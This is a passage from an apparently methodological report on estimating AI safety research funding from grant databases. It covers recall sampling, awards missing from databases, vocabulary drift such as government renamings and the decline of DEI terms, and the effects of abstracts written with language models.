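Reading more abstracts narrows the interval for recall, but slowly. A sample of 2,000 with the same 1% share would narrow it to about 59 to 78%, and would take 167 hours to read at five minutes per abstract. Checking more of the flagged awards would help much less. If the 75% came from a sample of 200 flagged awards, the uncertainty in that figure alone would move recall only between about 67 and 71%.

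The sample has to include awards that the AI filter rejected as well as those that failed the safety tag. Otherwise the analyst measures only the tag's recall and learns nothing about projects like Princeton's.

### Sampling likely misses more heavily

Coders can get a narrower interval from the same amount of reading by concentrating on near misses, such as awards with one relevant term but not enough to pass the search. For example, 2,000 of the 20,000 unflagged awards might be near misses, and these might contain 160 of the 200 missed safety awards. The coders could then read 200 near misses and 300 of the rest, instead of 500 awards chosen from the whole group. Each safety award found among the near misses would count as ten (2,000 / 200), and each one found among the rest would count as 60 (18,000 / 300).

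The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

√(N₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + N₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where N is the size of each group, n is the number of awards read from it and p is its share of safety awards. Here it is about 62 awards, compared with 89 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample would need about 1,000 awards to do as well.

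Reading only the near misses would be a mistake, because the analyst would have no evidence about the other 18,000 awards, which may include safety research written in unfamiliar terms. Even reading 300 of those awards leaves a lot of room for error. The coders would often find no safety awards among the 300, even though the full 18,000 could still contain more than 200. The method works best when most of the missed awards are among the near misses and the coders still read a good number of the rest.

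The missed awards may suggest new terms for the keyword list, but the revised list, like a revised prompt, needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

### Awards that the database leaves out

Both tests assume that the award is in the database. If it isn't, no search terms will find it, and a sample of unflagged records won't show that it's missing.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a likely example. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in 2026 and put total funding at £27 million. UKRI's *A guide to Gateway to Research* states that the database covers only projects that UKRI funds. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes some of the Alignment Project grants itself, and its model grant agreement lets partner funders use their own agreements. UKRI is one of the partners, so Gateway to Research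 may have records for some of the 60 projects, but the announcement doesn't list which funder pays for each one.

Systemic AI Safety grants are more likely to be in Gateway to Research. The AI Safety Institute chose the projects, but two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, administered the peer review and the award process. The institute also told applicants that UKRI would pay the lead organisation. CIFAR's grants should not be in the database, because CIFAR is a separate Canadian funder.

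| Programme | Grants | In Gateway to Research? | In Dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | 60 projects, £27 million in total funding | Unlikely for grants from DSIT; possible for any from UKRI | Unconfirmed; may vary by funder |
| Systemic AI Safety (UK) | 20, up to £200,000 each | Expected, but unconfirmed | Likely if UKRI publishes them |
| CIFAR Catalyst Grants (Canada) | 10, $100,000 each | No, because UKRI is not the funder | Unconfirmed; depends on whether Digital Science collects CIFAR's grants |

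These answers come from the funding arrangements, not from a search of either database. An analyst can settle the matter by looking up each award by title. Unusual project names such as "SAFEHAZ", "C3Infer" and "PRIV-LOC" make this easy for some of the Systemic grants. Searching by funder is less reliable because grantees describe the same programme differently. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, credits a UKRI grant, while Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* says the AI Security Institute funded PRIV-LOC. In April 2026, UKRI began to identify more clearly the programmes it manages for other bodies, but its list of the bodies it can identify includes neither DSIT nor the institute.

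Looking up a programme's awards by its funding call doesn't work in Gateway to Research either. Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard (2026), in *Demystifying Funding*, found no public link between projects and their funding calls, so they tried to connect them by matching application records to projects with the same reference number. They estimated that 98% of their matches were correct, but gave no figure for how many true matches they missed. Their method linked 27% of the applications. They attribute most of the rest to unfunded proposals, which have no project record, so the 27% doesn't measure recall.

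A lookup can fail even when the award is in the database. Thorne and colleagues found that 22,519 of 173,220 projects, or 13%, had no team members listed, so a search by researcher would miss them. A keyword list can match only the title if UKRI has replaced the abstract with a standard notice, which it does when the original is missing or contains sensitive information. UKRI also withholds 3.6% of projects entirely, because it has marked them as not for publication or has yet to identify the funder. New awards may not appear until the next quarterly update.

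Missing records limit the recall a search can achieve. In the worked example, the search found 450 of the roughly 650 safety awards in the database, a recall of 69%. If another 90 awards were missing from the database, the number made by the three programmes in the table, true recall would be 61%. Even a perfect search could find only 650 of the 740 awards, or 88%.

An analyst can fix this only by adding the missing awards by hand from funders' announcements and reporting them separately from the search results. The analyst must then check for duplicates, since a partner's records may already include some of the grants, and work out how much of the money is public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, so governments gave at most £21.4 million, and probably less, because other companies and foundations also contributed.

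It is also unclear how much of the £27 million went to the first 60 projects. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government announcement from February 2026, says the fund would make this sum available and mentions a second round. *The Alignment Project*, a later page from the UK AI Security Institute, says that over £27 million went to more than 60 projects in the first round and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Analysts adding these grants to a yearly total should use the amount of each award where possible, and should search just as hard for missing awards from earlier years. Otherwise, part of any apparent growth will come from having searched recent years more thoroughly.

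## Changes in the wording of grants

Over time, researchers change the words they use for the same kind of work, which is known as vocabulary drift. A fixed keyword list will then find more of their awards in some years than in others, even if an analyst searches every year equally thoroughly, and the analyst may mistake the difference for a change in funding.

### How drift creates a false trend

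Suppose a funder makes 1,000 AI awards in 2020 and another 1,000 in 2025, including 100 safety awards in each year. The phrase "AI safety" appears in 20% of the safety abstracts in 2020 and 40% in 2025. As the phrase becomes fashionable, its use in the other abstracts also rises, from 1% to 3%.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety awards | 100 | 100 |
| Safety awards that contain the phrase | 20 | 40 |
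| Other AI awards that contain the phrase | 9 | 27 |
| Total flagged | 29 | 67 |
| Recall | 20% | 40% |
| Precision | 69% | 60% |

A search for the phrase would report that safety research had more than doubled, although only the wording changed. The earlier formula for counts, F = T × R / P, shows how the error arises:

measured growth = true growth × (R₂ / R₁) × (P₁ / P₂)

In this example, the number of safety awards did not change, but recall doubled and the fall in precision raised the count by another 16%, so measured growth is 2.3-fold. Changes in wording can also hide real growth. If the number of safety awards doubled while the share using a term halved, a search for that term would find the same number as before.

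A longer keyword list gives some protection against changes in wording, because a researcher who drops one term may switch to another on the list. Counting each term separately also helps. If a single phrase accounts for the whole increase in matches, a change in wording is a likely explanation. Real growth is more likely when several unrelated safety terms rise together, though all of them could have become fashionable at once.

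### New official names

The wording of grants sometimes changes because governments rename their institutions. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A search for "AI safety" finds abstracts that use either institute's old name but may miss those that use the new one. Adding "AI security" would recover mentions of the British institute but not the American one, and would also bring in projects that use AI to protect computer networks. Applicants may also start to describe safety work as security research to suit the funder, although nobody appears to have measured this.

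A much larger change followed in the US on September 29, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order covers websites, reports and other public communications, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). It defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the term applies to a simple program for predicting crop yields as well as to the most capable systems.

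A filter that searched only for "artificial intelligence" could miss many AI awards. Suppose 600 of 1,000 AI abstracts contain the phrase, and half of those now use "Super Intelligence" instead. The filter would then find only 300 awards, and AI funding would appear to have halved. If 200 of the 300 missed abstracts also contain "machine learning", a filter that accepts either phrase would miss only 100 of them. Technical terms like this help because the order doesn't replace them.

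The new phrase is safe to add to an AI filter, but the abbreviation "SI" would produce false matches. It also stands for the International System of Units, and a search that ignores capitals would match "Si", the symbol for silicon. Under the OECD's rule for ambiguous terms, "SI" would have to be a non-core term.

The order creates the opposite problem for a safety list. "Superintelligence" has usually meant a hypothetical AI that far surpasses human abilities, so its use in an abstract was a fairly good sign of safety research in the narrow sense. If a fifth of all AI abstracts used it as a general name for AI, a safety list containing it would wrongly tag about 180 of the 900 non-safety awards, nearly twice the number of actual safety awards. The government writes the term as two words, so an exact search for the single word would avoid some of these errors. But researchers may not follow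 the official spelling, and some search programs treat the two spellings as the same.

Announcements from the US Department of Energy show how quickly a funder's language can change. In July, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) described the programme's projects as "AI-driven" science. In October, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) used "Super Intelligence" for 12 more projects, worth $159 million. Giella points out that half of the 12 entries still contain "AI". Of the first nine, four have "AI" in the title, and the other five contain only "SI" or "Super Intelligence". One of those five is a particle physics project, which a safety keyword list containing "super intelligence" would tag as AI safety research.

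Researchers who had applied before the order probably wrote the titles, and the department probably wrote the descriptions. Award abstracts may change just as unevenly. NSF has adopted the new term on its website and in the name of a competition, the "Presidential SI Challenge", for which it has announced funding opportunities. But these examples are NSF's own wording, and nobody appears to have published a count of the terms in award abstracts since the order. It is too early to expect much change, because most new awards come from proposals written before September. An analyst could check for a change by downloading NSF's records each month and counting the old and new terms separately.

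Old and new wording will probably coexist for years. The order has no deadline and doesn't require agencies to change documents they have already issued, according to *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026). *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department is keeping the old wording in legal language and historical records. California has told its agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", so a researcher with both state and federal grants might describe the same work in two ways.

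### The fall in DEI terms

Political pressure can also lead researchers to drop a term, whether or not they continue the work. The share of NSF awards containing DEI language fell from 34% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*. The conservative news site obtained the figures from DeepAudit, a nonprofit that used AI to analyse award abstracts from 1990 to 2025.

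The article doesn't explain how the AI identified DEI language or which terms the two percentages are based on. For a separate count of money, it lists seven terms: "equity", "diversity", "inclusion", "gender", "marginalize", "underrepresented" and "disparity". The total value of awards containing at least one of them fell from $3.4 billion in 2021 to $400 million in 2025. Like the Senate list, this count includes the full value of every matching award, so it overstates spending on DEI. The Senate committee's stricter search flagged only 10.8% of awards from an overlapping period, which shows how much the level depends on the method. The fall is more informative than the level, provided DeepAudit applied the same method to every year.

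A fall from 34% to 9% could mean that NSF funded fewer such projects, that researchers reworded their abstracts, or both. The measured share is the product of two others:

share with the terms = share of projects that involve DEI × share of those whose abstracts use the terms

Counting the abstracts that use DEI terms isn't enough to tell how much of the fall from 34% in 2022 to 9% in 2025 came from a change in wording. Even if every project that involved DEI in 2022 used the terms in its abstract, the 2025 figure could mean that 9% of projects involved DEI and all of them used the terms, that 18% did and half used them, or that 34% still did and only about a quarter used them.

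DeepAudit's director of technology, Leif Rasmussen, acknowledged this problem and said the team planned to follow researchers who had received funding for DEI projects, to see whether they still get grants and describe them differently. The College Fix reported that Rasmussen had also found a steep increase in DEI-related terms between 1990 and 2020, but applicants may have added some of them to please reviewers.

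Better evidence of rewording comes from NIH. A study described in BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants. Grantees had deleted diversity words at ten times the rate of other words. Because each pair of abstracts belonged to the same grant, changes in which projects NIH funded can't explain the difference. Some grantees may also have changed their research plans, but the pattern fits reports that they were trying to avoid government review.

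Across all 17,701 grants in the study, the frequency of diversity words fell by 51% between October and November 2024, from 11.11 to 5.42 per 1,000 words. Between January 2024 and June 2025 it fell by only 25%, so the size of the measured fall depends on which months are compared.

Researchers had a clear reason to reword their proposals. Like NSF, NIH and other agencies used keyword searches to choose grants to cut, though with fewer terms, according to *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (University of Florida Office of Educational Research, 2026). NPR (2025) described a neuroendocrinologist who had an NSF grant to include more people from minority groups in a study of fathers' brains. The proposal contained "diverse" and "underrepresented", both on NSF's list at the time. A proposal for the same study could instead describe a "representative sample"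 of fathers, and a search for the original words would miss it.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect on AI fairness research, but it could be large. Applicants studying whether face recognition fails more often for some ethnic groups could write that they aim for "consistent accuracy for all users" instead of less "bias". A list of fairness terms would then miss the grant, even though its subject was the same. Analysts who count fairness as safety research should therefore publish totals with and without fairness grants, at least for years after 2023.

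### Abstracts written with language models

Many researchers now use language models to write or edit their abstracts. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) looked for signs of this in 221,425 funded abstracts from late 2017 to mid-2026. Naser counted 68 words and short phrases that language models tend to overuse, comparing abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

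| Funder | Abstracts | Markers per 100,000 words, before | Markers per 100,000 words, after | Increase | Abstracts probably written with substantial help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 96,020 | 275 | 417 | 52% | 4.0–8.4% |
| NIH | 80,496 | 267 | 339 | 27% | 1.4–3.7% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224 | 344 | 54% | 2.8–6.8% |

To get the last column, Naser found the marker rates that only 5% and 1% of earlier abstracts had exceeded, then calculated how much larger a share of later abstracts exceeded them. For example, if 12% of later abstracts exceeded the rate that 5% had exceeded before, the excess would be seven percentage points. Naser treats these estimates as lower bounds, assuming that writing habits would otherwise have stayed the same. The length of abstracts and sentences hardly changed, so the difference is mainly in word choice. NSF's computing directorate, which funds much of its AI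 research, had one of the agency's largest increases.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, used a different method on NSF and NIH awards and on confidential proposals from two large US universities. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, then compared the words in the originals with those in the rewritten versions. This let them estimate the share of sentences in later abstracts that a language model had written or modified. A simplified version with one word shows the idea. If the word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of rewritten ones and 2% of sentences in new abstracts, the estimated share is

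(0.02 − 0.01) / (0.11 − 0.01) = 10%

This calculation is the same as the correction for a classifier's errors and has the same weakness. The estimate will be wrong if people's own writing changes or if newer models tend to use different words.

The estimated use of language models rose sharply from 2023. Awards and proposals split into two groups, one with almost no sign of a language model and another with signs of one in typically about 10 to 15% of sentences. A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined companies' applications to Horizon Europe between 2021 and 2024. By 2024 about 40% of the abstracts contained some AI-generated text, according to SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing*. The three results are compatible because Naser estimated the share of abstracts with unusually many markers, Qian and colleagues estimated the share of sentences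 with signs of a language model, and the EU study estimated the share of proposals with any AI-generated text. The EU figure also includes unfunded proposals.

None of these studies tested whether language models affect a search for AI safety awards, so what follows is inference. Models could raise a word list's recall if they replace unusual expressions such as "learning-enabled systems" with standard ones such as "AI systems". They could lower its precision if they add words such as "robust" and "trustworthy" to ordinary AI abstracts. Naser's paper doesn't list the 68 markers, so it isn't clear whether any are also common safety terms.

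Small changes in wording could distort a trained classifier's counts. Suppose 500 of 10,000 AI awards concern safety, and the classifier finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 590 awards in total. If smoother prose raised the false-positive rate to 3%, it would flag 685, and safety research would appear to have grown by 16%.

Methods based on meaning may be less sensitive to style. Qian and colleagues represented each abstract as a vector and measured its distance from the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before. When they rewrote the 2021 abstracts with a language model, the average distance barely changed. This suggests that rewording may also have little effect on classifiers that use similar vectors, although some awards could still change labels.

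The same study found a change that rewording can't easily explain. When an investigator's abstract showed more use of a language model, it also tended to be less distinctive, meaning closer to work the agency had recently funded. Distinctiveness was about five percentile points lower at high use than at low use for NSF awards, and about four points lower for NIH awards. Qian and colleagues present this as a correlation, not proof that the models caused it. If the ideas are becoming more alike, part of the apparent drift may be a real change in the research.

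Comparisons within Europe may need extra care because the EU study found more use of language models by small firms and in countries with lower English proficiency. If the models replace local expressions with standard English terms, a keyword list could show AI safety research growing faster in those countries even if it grew at the same rate everywhere.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to give each term on the list a start or end date. For federal awards, "super intelligence" could enter the AI filter on September 29, 2026. From the same day, "superintelligence" could stop being a core safety term and count only when it appears with a second term, such as "alignment" or "oversight". The dates can only be approximate, because an award made in December may have an abstract written the previous spring. Adjusting the list each year also gives analysts many chances to produce a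 trend they expect, so they should also publish the results from an unchanged list.

Hand-coded samples from every year are the most direct check, because they show whether recall and precision have changed. But reading 800 abstracts from each of ten years would take a coder about 667 hours at five minutes each. In the earlier example, a sample of that size could only place recall between 66 and 90%, so it could detect a doubling of recall but not a rise of five points. Sampling only the first and last years would take less time, but it would test only the overall growth, not the changes in between.

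Coders' standards can also change over time. If one person reads the 2020 awards in 2021 and another reads the 2025 awards in 2026, any difference in what they count as safety research will look like a change in funding. Mixing the years, hiding the dates and having the same people read every award under one written definition reduces this risk. The text will sometimes reveal the year anyway, since an abstract about ChatGPT can't come from 2019.

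Retraining a classifier on recent awards can restore its recall on new vocabulary, but comparing the new version's results with the old version's creates another false trend. Suppose the old classifier found 200 safety awards in 2024 and the retrained one finds 300 in 2025, an apparent growth of 50%. If the retrained classifier finds 280 when run on the 2024 awards, the growth is only 7%. Changing the keyword list, prompt or language model causes the same problem. After any such change, the analyst should run the current method over all past years and replace the old series.

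A single method may be more accurate in some years than in others. Training a classifier on examples from the whole period reduces this problem, but researchers still need hand-coded samples to measure what remains. Naser warns that the rate of marker words is "not a stable instrument", because models, the words they overuse and writers' awareness of those words all change. At NSF and UKRI the rate has recently fallen well below its peak, and nobody knows whether researchers use language models less or the models simply write differently. Safety terms have the same weakness, since their meaning and popularity also change.

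Rerunning a method on past years also assumes that the old records still have their original text. The NIH study shows that the abstract of a continuing grant can change from one year to the next. Analysts should therefore keep dated copies of the records they download. Otherwise they may unknowingly search a rewritten abstract and conclude that the earlier research never existed.

### New words for old work and new work that needed a word

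New terms can come from drift or from new research. "Super Intelligence" in the executive order is a new name for something that already had one. Similarly, "Latinx" appeared in no NSF abstract until 2018, according to the Washington Free Beacon, but researchers had studied Latino communities long before. By contrast, research on how to keep people from using prompts to get around a chatbot's safety rules needed new words because such chatbots hardly existed before. An increase in those words partly reflects new research, so an analyst who corrected for all of it would hide real growth.

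To tell whether a rise in awards that use a new term reflects new research or a change of name, an analyst can define the research without using the term, then have coders look for it in earlier awards. For "AI control", the definition might be "methods for keeping an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to evade its overseers". If coders find similar projects from 2018 under "human oversight" or "secure autonomy", at least part of the rise is a change of name. If they find almost none in a large enough sample, most of the rise is probably new research.

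When an increase includes both new and renamed work, following the same researchers over time helps separate the two. Suppose awards containing "alignment" rise from 10 to 80, and all of them concern AI safety. Coders find that 40 of the additional 70 continue projects that the same teams used to describe as "safe reinforcement learning", and that the other 30 are new work. If the earlier projects also counted as safety research, the starting figure should be 50, and the true increase is 30 awards, or 60%, rather than eightfold. This method works less well when a team has changed both its vocabulary and its subject, because whether the work counts as the same then depends on how broadly the analyst defines the topic. The analyst should write down the rule for deciding this before counting the awards.
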